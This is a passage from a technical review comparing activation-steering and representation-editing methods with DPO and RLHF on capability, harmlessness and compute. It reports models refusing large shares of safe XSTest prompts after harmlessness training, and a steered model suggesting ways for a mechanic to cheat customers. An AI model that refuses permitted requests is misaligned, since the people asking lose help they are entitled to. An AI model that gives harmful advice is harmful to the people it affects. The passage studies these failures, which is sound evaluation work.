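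Zhang and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises success on a single attempt, but that the model without this training can do better when both get many attempts. This suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who checked the intermediate steps as well as the final answer and reported that such training expanded reasoning ability. The question is still open for reasoning, and neither result concerns human preferences.

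ConFiQA, which uses deliberately false texts, offers more direct evidence. One text gives Edgar Allan Poe's genre as dance music. Llama-3-8B answered Gothic fiction, but when Zhang and colleagues removed a single attention head, it answered dance music. They ran 866 questions and confirmed ten such reversals, but they warn that these cases were selected and do not estimate how often reversals happen. In those ten cases, the model could already answer from the text, but a single head prevented it from doing so.

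The CAST tasks satisfy the first premise almost by design. Even without DPO, Llama-3-8B usually gave the answer in the text on ConFiQA, and the LION model's summaries usually beat the human-written ones. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about preferences that require abilities the starting model lacks, such as recognising a subtle medical risk it knows nothing about.

### How much information post-training adds

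The idea that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pre-training, and that later training only brings them out, is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned it into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that performance:

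$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter, all compressed. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the length of the shortest that worked, which is an upper bound.

The pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. This supports the second premise, because 545 bytes can't contain much mathematics.

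The starting checkpoint makes a large difference, however. Pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included training data for both tests, which could explain part of the drop in bits needed.

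CAST's largest controller has 16,384 numbers, or about 520,000 bits at 32 bits each. That is far more than the post-trained Olmo model needed on these tests, and about a tenth of what the pre-trained one needed for GSM8K. The comparison is rough, because neither test measures human preference and a controller may use its bits inefficiently. But it suggests that a small edit could match DPO on an instruction-tuned model but not on one that has only been pre-trained. RAHF includes a preference-learning stage for a similar reason.

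Post-training also raised scores above the best the researchers got from the pre-trained models. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training therefore did more than a short program could, either by adding some ability or by bringing out ability that none of their adaptation methods could reach.

### Reinforcement learning with very small updates

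Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few trained numbers reinforcement learning needs. Their method, TinyLoRA, factors each weight matrix $W$ into frozen parts $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ that capture its main directions, then adds

$$W' = W + U\Sigma \Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big) V^\top$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, so training changes only the few numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

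Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not. A preference label also carries at most one bit, but DPO, like SFT, usually trains on fixed responses. Morris and colleagues did not test DPO, so it is unclear whether it would need 13 numbers or a million.

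Morris and colleagues' results also depend on the starting model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training just 196 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered 87% of the gain from full training. It recovered only 29% on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, apparently a version without instruction tuning. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

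*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors alone recovered the mathematics performance of models fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, though it warns that other tasks and model sizes may need more capacity. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that the vector at the last layer mostly affected the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. A vector that gets the model to start working step by step is drawing on mathematics the model already knows.

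The broadest test is by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They then froze each starting model and trained one fixed vector for each of 16 layers, by default, to imitate the version trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain.

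This is good evidence for the third premise, with two reservations. First, the vectors were learned from a teacher model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. They compress the result of that training, but this does not show that a researcher could find the same vectors from preference pairs. Second, all the rewards were checkable, and Cai and colleagues say they have not tested RLHF or open-ended writing.

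### Where a fixed shift falls short

There is a mathematical reason why DPO can look like a fixed shift. As *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out, the gap in log-probability between two possible next tokens is

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state and $e_y$ is the model's output vector for token $y$. For this one pair of tokens, the most direct way to widen the gap is always to move $h$ along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, whatever the prompt. Under a local linear approximation, DPO does about the same.

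Real preferences involve many tokens, and the better token depends on the prompt. Suppose a model scores "Sure" one point above "Sorry" for a dangerous request and one point below it for a harmless request, so it gets both wrong. A fixed vector added to the final hidden state adds the same amount, $c$, to the score for "Sure" minus the score for "Sorry" in both cases. Fixing the first answer requires $c < -1$ and fixing the second requires $c > 1$, so no fixed vector can do both.

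This limit does not apply at earlier layers, because later layers can turn the same shift into different effects in different contexts. Cai and colleagues' results fit this account. Their fixed vectors worked well at low and middle layers but poorly near the output. Performance improved at all four late layers they tested when each token's hidden state set the strength of the shift. A constant-strength edit with the same number of parameters did not give this improvement.

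Fixed-vector methods such as PaLRS and BiPO add the same shift to every input's hidden state, so they depend on later layers to supply the context. Changing a weight matrix gives a different shift for each input, since $(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$ and the second term depends on $h$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends this to a first-order equivalence between weight changes and activation changes, and reports steering accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. It cautions that the equivalence may break down for large changes. Combining weight and activation changes also beat either one alone, so the two are not fully interchangeable in practice.

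The distance between the starting model and the target matters too. When Cai and colleagues replaced the teacher with models not produced by reinforcement learning on the same starting model, their fixed vectors did much worse and sometimes failed completely. In a separate test with a wide gap between student and teacher, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors, though the three were about equal when the gap was small. DPO on a fresh SFT model, using responses written by other models, could easily involve a wide gap.

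Pursuing several goals at once is harder still. La Cava and Tagarelli tested their mathematics and code vectors only one at a time, and some worsened performance on the other task. The mathematics vector lowered Llama 3B's score on the HumanEval coding test from 0.60 to 0.56. A general assistant would need some way to choose a vector for each request, or a combination that works for all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that the joint effect of several edits can differ from the sum of their separate effects, so adding the vectors may not work.

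Their paper does include a proof that small edits can help. If the preference objective $J$ has slope $\gamma > 0$ along the best direction at one location, and its curvature is at most $L$, then an edit of size $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$J(\epsilon) - J(0) \ge \epsilon\gamma - \tfrac{L}{2}\epsilon^2$$

for edits small enough to stay in the region where the curvature bound applies. The largest improvement this can guarantee is $\gamma^2/2L$, at $\epsilon = \gamma/L$. That may be far less than DPO achieves, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that one location need not be able to reproduce an arbitrary optimised model.

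### What DPO changes inside Llama-3-8B

Zhang and colleagues also ran CAST's component-removal test on all 32 attention layers of Llama-3-8B, before and after DPO, using 300 ConFiQA questions. Before DPO, for 283 of the questions, at least one layer clearly supported the preferred answer and another clearly opposed it.

DPO changed a layer's effect on a question by 1.00 on average (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04), measured in the token scores that go into the softmax. The mean effect changed sign in eight of the 32 layers. It stayed negative in another 11, which means those layers still worked against the preferred answer on average. For eight of those 11, the 95% interval was entirely below zero, whereas only four layers in the starting model had such an interval. DPO therefore did not work simply by removing negative effects, although larger token scores after DPO could also have made every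 effect look bigger.

On summarisation, the heads' effects depended more on the input after DPO. In the LION model, 120 of the 256 heads scanned had sizeable effects in both directions before DPO, with each direction appearing on at least a tenth of the posts. After DPO, the number rose to 189.

These results don't show whether DPO amounts to a fixed shift, because removing a component measures how much the output depends on it, not how far DPO has moved the hidden states. The sign changes don't rule out a fixed shift, since a constant vector added at an early layer changes the input to every later layer and could reverse some of their effects. The 11 negative layers aren't evidence for a fixed shift either, since a layer can keep the sign of its effect while computing something quite different.

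A direct test would run both models on the same text, take the difference in hidden states $d(x) = h_{\text{DPO}}(x) - h_0(x)$, and calculate how much of it is common to all inputs:

$$F = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[d(x)]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|d(x)\|^2\big]}$$

$F$ is 1 if every input shifts identically and 0 if the shifts cancel out. The researcher would then add the average difference to the starting model and measure how much of DPO's gain this recovers, because even a small shift common to all inputs might produce most of the behaviour. The CAST paper does not report such a test.

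### Whether the gap changes with model size

Only PaLRS has been compared with DPO at several sizes in one model family, and the results show no clear trend. La Cava and Tagarelli write that smaller Llama models gained relatively more from steering. In percentage points, though, the gain on GSM8K rises from about 7 for the 1B model to 9 for the 8B model, while the gain on HumanEval falls from 10 to 2. From the smallest model to the largest, PaLRS's lead over the better baseline is 0, 8 and 7 points on GSM8K and 5, 6 and 0 on HumanEval. Because the baselines are so weak, even a clear trend would be little evidence about DPO.

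Two studies found that larger models are harder to steer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied contrastive activation addition to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and measured how often they chose to refuse a dangerous request. They fitted the peak effect $y$ to the size $x$ with

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\, e^{-0.42x}$$

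If $x$ is in billions, the formula gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion. A curve with three free constants can fit three points almost perfectly, so the formula is weak evidence of a scaling law. Ali and colleagues also leave stronger steering of the larger models to future work. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined measure of success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in eight of 16 configurations and the larger in two.

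Other results suggest the opposite. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get close to full fine-tuning. On their benchmark averages, training 16 parameters achieved 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while training 13 achieved 66% on the 7-billion version. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on three commonsense and reading tests by 0.6 to 1.8 points, but it reports no DPO or RLHF baseline for large models.

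The results may conflict because the researchers found their edits differently. Ali and colleagues averaged differences between activations, as PaLRS does. Morris and colleagues trained their update using the results it produced, which is closer to BiPO and CAST. Trained edits might therefore lose less of their effect as models grow. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* introduced a preference-based objective for training steering that beat BiPO on four sizes of Gemma model, but its main comparison is with prompting, not DPO. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a second network to generate steering vectors, narrowed the gap with fine-tuning and calls for tests at a variety of scales.

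Nobody appears to have compared any of the seven methods with DPO or PPO on a model above 8 billion parameters, or measured how the gap to well-tuned DPO changes with model size. The existing comparisons also don't include a model that has only been pre-trained, which preference training would have the most room to improve.

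## What the harmlessness tests cover

Preference alignment also aims to make a model less harmful, and a method can match DPO on helpfulness without achieving this. There is some evidence on harmlessness for each of RAHF, RE-Control and Pref-CTRL. The experiments that compared PaLRS and CAST with DPO did not test harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues say their metrics are not a comprehensive safety assessment.

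### What "harmless" means in these papers

"Harmless" has no fixed definition in these tests. In the RAHF experiments, the "good" instruction asks for responses that are "harmless, safe, ethical, socially unbiased", along with about ten other qualities. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL use the meaning from the HH-RLHF dataset, which deliberately left harm undefined. Crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses out of a model, then marked which of two responses was more harmful. A "harmless" response in that dataset is therefore one that a crowdworker found less harmful than a single alternative. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset and found prompts about subjects ranging from violent crime to what someone would write in alphabet soup.

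The table lists what a fuller test would include and the nearest thing to it in the comparisons with PPO or DPO.

| What a fuller test would measure | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Part of the overall win rate on HH-RLHF (RE-Control, Pref-CTRL) |
| Answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous | None |
| Staying safe over several turns | None; HH-RLHF prompts can include earlier turns, but the model writes one reply |
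| Staying safe under adversarial prompts | Only the crowdworkers' own attempts in HH-RLHF |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA (RAHF) |
| Side effects on other traits, such as bias | ToxiGen (RAHF) |

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need to be measured together, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests, despite being useless. Multi-turn conversations matter because a user can approach a harmful request gradually. Ashrafi and colleagues list their focus on single-turn prompts as a limitation, and they instruct the judge in their prompt to disregard any earlier exchanges. Robustness to deliberate attack also needs its own test, similar to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which checks whether steering still works under stress without retuning.

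### RAHF on ToxiGen

Liu and colleagues used ToxiGen to check that RAHF had not made the model less safe. ToxiGen is a dataset of harmful and benign statements, and many of the harmful ones are harmful only by implication. The score is the model's accuracy at identifying which statements are harmful.

| Method | ToxiGen accuracy | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | 49.89 | −9.37 |
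| HIR | 43.09 | −16.17 |
| PPO | 48.62 | −10.64 |
| DPO | 59.26 | – |
| RAHF-Dual | 50.85 | −8.41 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 67.45 | +8.19 |

RAHF-SCIT is eight points better than DPO and RAHF-Dual is eight points worse, so the two variants of RAHF support opposite conclusions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap. All six scores fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 940, and with that many statements, the 95% interval for each gap is about ±4.4 points.

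Liu and colleagues conclude that RAHF did not harm the model's safety and that RAHF-SCIT made the model significantly better at identifying harmful statements. The scores support the claim about RAHF-SCIT. The claim that RAHF did no harm is harder to assess because they report no ToxiGen score for the Base Model, from which training started. On this test, RAHF-Dual is about as accurate as plain SFT but less accurate than DPO.

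The low scores are also hard to interpret. If half the statements are harmful, guessing gives 50%, and SFT, PPO and RAHF-Dual are all within 1.4 points of that. These models may have been unable to do the task in the format used, in which case their scores would be weak evidence of how harmful they are.

The two RAHF variants differ by 17 points on ToxiGen but by only half a point on AlpacaEval, so a judge's overall preference did not reveal the ToxiGen gap. The gap may come from the first stage of training, where RAHF-SCIT learns to tell apart two instructions that explicitly mention harm and social bias, while the two helper models in RAHF-Dual learn only from responses. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

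A high ToxiGen score shows that a model can recognise a harmful statement, but not that it would refuse to write one. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF with PPO and DPO. The models became better at recognising morally wrong actions, but the toxicity of their own writing hardly changed. Before training, they failed to recognise a morally wrong action 56.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

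### One score for helpfulness and harmlessness

RE-Control and Pref-CTRL have a more direct test, because the models answer prompts from HH-RLHF and some of those prompts ask for something harmful. The trouble is that the published win rates combine two kinds of prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 73% of the dataset comes from its helpfulness part, where people asked for ordinary help with topics such as cooking and history. If the test prompts have the same mix, the overall win rate is

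$$W = 0.73\, W_{\text{helpful}} + 0.27\, W_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a method gains four points on the helpfulness prompts and loses ten on the harmlessness prompts. Its overall win rate rises by 0.2 points, although it has become much worse at handling harmful requests.

The judges' scores also combine helpfulness and harmlessness. Ashrafi and colleagues asked judges to give each answer one overall score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. A judge could therefore reward a detailed answer to a harmful question for its detail. Kong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar list of criteria and used 300 prompts, of which only about 80 would be harmlessness prompts.

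The reference responses are another problem. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmlessness part by hand:

| Type of preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Acceptable: a refusal or a useful explanation of the harm | 11.8% |

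Only one person labelled each response, so these shares are approximate. If the test set is similar, a sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 270 harmlessness prompts, of which only about 32 would have an acceptable reference. A model can beat many of the other references with a response that is still harmful, or with any coherent sentence.

Ashrafi and colleagues also print some responses in full. In one conversation, a mechanic asks for more ways to cheat customers. With RE-Control, the model suggests charging for unneeded repairs, while with Pref-CTRL it refuses and proposes honest ways to earn more. In another, a user asks about sneaking into a cinema after it closes, and the model with Pref-CTRL confirms that some people try this, then warns against it. The paper shows no DPO responses to these prompts, and a few selected examples can't establish how often a model refuses. Anyone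 with the saved responses could get a much clearer answer by counting refusals separately for the two parts of HH-RLHF.

### Tests on new safety prompts

Ashrafi and colleagues also tested Pref-CTRL on two datasets that its value network was not trained on. The more relevant to safety is PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels that cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The other, Nectar, contains ranked responses from many models and is not specifically about safety. Each table cell gives RE-Control's win rate, then Pref-CTRL's.

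| Value network trained on | Tested on | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81 / 83 | 73 / 75 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78 / 80 | 65 / 67 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.67 / 32.33 | 33.67 / 35.67 |

Pref-CTRL is ahead in all six cells, but by two points at most. Ashrafi and colleagues say they sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, which would give an unpaired 95% interval of about ±4 points on the gap. The real samples may have been smaller. A win rate of 30.67% can't be a count out of 1,000, though it fits 92 out of 300. The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF are all whole percentages, which could be due to rounding or to a sample of 100 prompts, where a two-point gap would be a difference of two responses.

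Ashrafi and colleagues did not include DPO in this test, even though they had trained DPO models on both SHP and HH-RLHF. The results therefore show how Pref-CTRL compares with RE-Control on unfamiliar safety prompts, but not whether either performs as well as DPO.

Training on SHP, which consists of Reddit comments, gave higher win rates on PKU-SafeRLHF than training on HH-RLHF, which includes examples about harm. The difference for Pref-CTRL is three points with the Llama judge and eight with the DeepSeek judge. This may be noise, or it may be because the judges mainly rewarded general quality. PKU-SafeRLHF would have allowed a better test, because Ji and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained a moderation model that accounts for severity, and a model like that could grade each new response for harm alone.

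Kong and colleagues ran a similar test with HarmfulQA. They added a prompt instruction to be helpful and harmless, and trained the value network on HH-RLHF. RE-Control had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, but it was compared with other methods that work during generation, not with PPO or DPO. GPT-4 judged each response against the unsteered model's, so a dangerous response could win if the unsteered model's was slightly worse.

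### Side effects of steering

A method can also improve one safety behaviour while damaging others. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, including refusal, bias, hallucination, honesty, sycophancy and similar social behaviours, and moral and political judgement. It uses ToxiGen to test explicit bias, not refusal.

They applied five steering methods to three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each time they steered toward one goal, such as fewer hallucinations or less bias, and measured the effect on everything else. If $y_d$ is a model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, then

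$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $T$ is the set of target datasets and $O$ the set of all others. Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If two other scores move by +6 and −8 points, the entanglement is about 7 points. Because the formula squares the changes, improvements count as much as declines, and high entanglement isn't always bad.

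Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. Their average entanglement was above 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2%. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another. Some side effects were good, as when one method reduced hallucinations on Llama and improved some of its social behaviours.

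By default, Siu and colleagues limited the size of the intervention by rejecting any setting that produced an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Dropping this rule often more than doubled the entanglement. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target reduced it again in most cases, but not for bias, because too many prompts met the condition.

The benchmark doesn't include any of the seven methods compared here. The most similar methods it tests average differences between activations, as PaLRS does. It also has no DPO or RLHF baseline, so it shows that steering has side effects but not whether they are worse than those of preference training.

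In the newest study, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested steering during training. They fine-tuned models on data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination while adding a vector for the unwanted trait, so that fine-tuning would shift the weights less toward that trait. They removed the vector afterwards, so the lasting change is in the weights, as with RAHF.

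Tang and colleagues used three tests of harmful requests. HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure how far a model complies with them. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that can trigger needless refusals, and they report compliance with the unsafe ones. Lower scores are safer on all three tests. The table gives the results for sycophancy, without steering and at the highest steering strength.

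| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 11.9 | not given | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 14 | 17 → 5 | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 → 48 | 67 → 61 | 42 → 59 |

On every model, results on at least two tests moved in opposite directions. The steered 14-billion-parameter model looked safer on StrongREJECT, but it complied with 17 points more of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. RAHF's safety check uses only one benchmark, so it could be misleading in the same way.

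Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect. HarmBench scores fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% on the larger one. Much of this drop may have come from reversing the effects of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had left the models far more compliant than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Scores on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, moved by no more than 2.1 points in any series of steering strengths, so a capability test would not have revealed these changes.

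Tang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts may be noise. They also don't report how often the models refused XSTest's safe prompts. A model that had become more likely to refuse prompts of all kinds would look safer on all three measures.

### Whether DPO and RLHF fail in the same ways

DPO and RLHF also have safety failures. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the models' agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%. Averaged over PPO and DPO, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. SFT on the preferred responses caused most of the increase in bias and the drop in truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the increase in leaks. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users.

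Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with DPO, once on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and once on the whole dataset. They chose models with little earlier safety training so they could attribute any change to the data. Each cell gives the share of XSTest prompts the model refused after training on the helpfulness part, then the share it refused after training on the whole dataset.

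| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% → 61.2% | 0.1% → 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% → 44.2% | 0.1% → 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% → 62.5% | 0.1% → 26.0% |

Training on the harmlessness data made all three models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between one in six and one in three safe ones. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Some of its apparent caution was a failure to interpret the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its responses, often for this reason. This is unsurprising because many of the preferred responses in the dataset are failures too.

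Hidden-state methods will probably fail in similar ways to DPO when they learn from the same preference pairs. Pref-CTRL's margin loss and DPO both favour whichever response is labelled as preferred, whether it is a thoughtful refusal or nonsense, so bad labels can steer either method toward bad responses.

The way a method intervenes could still affect how well it separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward more refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse every prompt. DPO made models too cautious, but they still refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones. Steering with a fixed vector may not preserve that difference. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, which adapt the shift to each token, might do better, but nobody has reported how often models refuse safe prompts under either method.

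The studies of steering and of preference training measure some of the same traits, including sycophancy, bias and truthfulness, but they use different models, goals and training data. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, a researcher could train DPO and a hidden-state method from one checkpoint on the same HH-RLHF pairs, then run both on XSTest. The labels would be the likely cause if both models refused the same safe prompts, while the steering would be the more likely cause if only the steered model refused them.

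## Whether the methods save compute and parameters

Most of the papers on hidden-state methods present low cost as one of their main attractions. "Cost" can mean several things:

- **Trainable parameters:** how many numbers training changes.
- **Training compute:** how much arithmetic training takes.
- **Memory:** how much a GPU has to hold at once.
- **Search:** how many extra runs it takes to choose the settings.
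- **Running cost:** how much work the method adds to each token the model generates.

A method that saves parameters can still need extra compute. CAST's final controllers have as few as 256 parameters, but choosing where to put them requires scanning more than a hundred attention heads. RE-Control doesn't change the language model's weights, but it adds computation for every token.

### Few trained parameters, much the same compute

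The table lists parameter counts for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and hidden states of 4,096 entries. The papers do not list which matrices were adapted with LoRA, so its parameters are counted on the assumption that two matrices in each of 32 layers have adapters.

| Method | Numbers trained | Numbers kept for use |
|---|---|---|
| DPO in the RE-Control and Pref-CTRL experiments (rank 8) | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
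| DPO in the RAHF experiments (rank 16) | 6.7 billion for SFT, then 8.4 million | 8.4 million on top of a full model |
| RAHF-Dual | 13.5 billion for two helpers, then 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, three-layer value network | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| BiPO on LION | 57,344 across 14 candidate layers | 4,096 |
| CAST on LION | 16,384 across 16 candidate heads | 8,192 |
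| PaLRS on Llama 8B | 0 | 4,096 |

The value network in RE-Control and Pref-CTRL is about eight times as large as the DPO adapter it is compared with. Even if that adapter covered every weight matrix in the model's layers, it would have only about 20 million parameters.

BiPO and CAST do train far fewer numbers than DPO, but this saves less compute than one might expect. A forward pass through a model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training adds a backward pass, which carries the gradient back through the hidden states and then works out how to change each trained weight. If $p$ of the weights are in training, the total per token is roughly

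$$C = \underbrace{2N}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{2N}_{\text{gradient through the hidden states}} + \underbrace{2p}_{\text{gradient for trained weights}}$$

With full fine-tuning, $p = N$ and the total is $6N$, or 42 billion operations per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a LoRA adapter of 8 million parameters, the total is about $4N$, or 28 billion, which is 67% of the full fine-tuning total and matches the figure Thinking Machines gives for LoRA. Training only 13 parameters still takes about 28 billion operations, because backpropagation still has to pass through the frozen model to reach them.

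An edit at layer $\ell$ of $L$ saves a little more compute because the backward pass can stop at that layer. The total compute is then $2N + 2N(1-\ell/L)$, or $3N$ for an edit halfway up the model. A LoRA adapter confined to the upper half of the model would save the same amount.

LoRA already provides nearly all the memory savings that a CAST controller could. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes when each weight is stored at 16 bits. Full training with the Adam optimiser commonly needs about 16 bytes per trained weight, or 112 gigabytes. LoRA cuts this to 14 gigabytes for the frozen weights plus about 0.13 for the adapter and its optimiser, not counting the intermediate results that every form of backpropagation stores. Replacing the adapter with a CAST controller can save at most the 0.13 gigabytes.

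### RAHF against PPO and DPO

Liu and colleagues call RAHF computationally efficient and say it aligns models "at a lower computational cost", but they give no running times, memory use or operation counts. Their training settings allow a rough estimate of the compute.

RAHF-Dual trains two helper models and then an adapter. The settings list no LoRA rank for the helpers, so they appear to be fully fine-tuned. The DPO baseline has fewer training stages because it needs only an adapter and the helper trained on preferred responses, which it uses as its reference.

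Counting passes through the data changes the compute comparison. If one forward pass over one response is one unit, full training takes three units per response and LoRA training takes two. SFT ran for two epochs on one response per pair, which takes six units. RAHF-Dual does this twice, for 12 units. DPO ran for three epochs on both responses, which adds 12 units for training, plus two to compute the reference model's stored probabilities. RAHF-SCIT scores both responses under both instructions for two epochs, which takes 24 units per pair.

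In RAHF's final stage, each example needs up to five units: two for the contrasting hidden states, one for the base model and two for the adapter. The table uses an illustrative size of 20,000 pairs for each part of the dataset.

| Method | Units per pair | Final stage | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual | 12 | 100,000 | 340,000 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 24 | 40,000 | 520,000 |
| DPO, three epochs as in the paper | 20 | – | 400,000 |
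| DPO, one epoch | 12 | – | 240,000 |
| PPO | 18 for the reward model | 440,000 | 800,000 |

RAHF-Dual uses an estimated 15% less compute than the three-epoch DPO run and about 40% more than a one-epoch run. RAHF-SCIT uses more than either DPO run. With fewer than 12,500 pairs, RAHF-Dual would also lose its advantage over the three-epoch run. These estimates don't support a general claim that RAHF uses less compute than DPO. Liu and colleagues themselves list DPO's family of methods among the "computationally lightweight alternatives" to reinforcement learning.

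The claim is more plausible for PPO. Each PPO response takes about 11 units of compute: one to generate it, four for the networks that score it, and six to update the model and the value function. This assumes that all four networks are the same size, which the paper does not state, and that PPO went through its prompts twice. With a small reward model and value function, PPO might need less arithmetic than RAHF. But it would still have to generate its responses one token at a time, which is much slower than processing finished ones, and keep several networks in memory.

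After training, neither RAHF nor DPO needs to slow the model down. The adapter's product $BA$ can simply become part of the weight matrix.

### What RE-Control and Pref-CTRL add to every token

RE-Control and Pref-CTRL move part of the cost from training to use. For each token, the method takes $k$ gradient steps through a value network with $p$ parameters. A step costs about $4p$ operations, so the extra work relative to the model's own forward pass is

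$$\frac{4kp}{2N} = \frac{2kp}{N}$$

Ashrafi and colleagues run Pref-CTRL with 100 steps and a network of 33.6 million parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio of added arithmetic to the model's own is 0.96, so Pref-CTRL nearly doubles the arithmetic for each generated token. They don't report inference times, but Kong and colleagues do, and those times can be used to check the formula.

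| Model and dataset | Steps per token | Calculated extra work | Hours without → with RE-Control | Measured extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 30 | 29% | 0.60 → 0.85 | 42% |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 200 | 106% | 0.67 → 1.93 | 188% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 50 | 24% | 0.13 → 0.21 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 30 | 13% | 0.13 → 0.21 | 62% |

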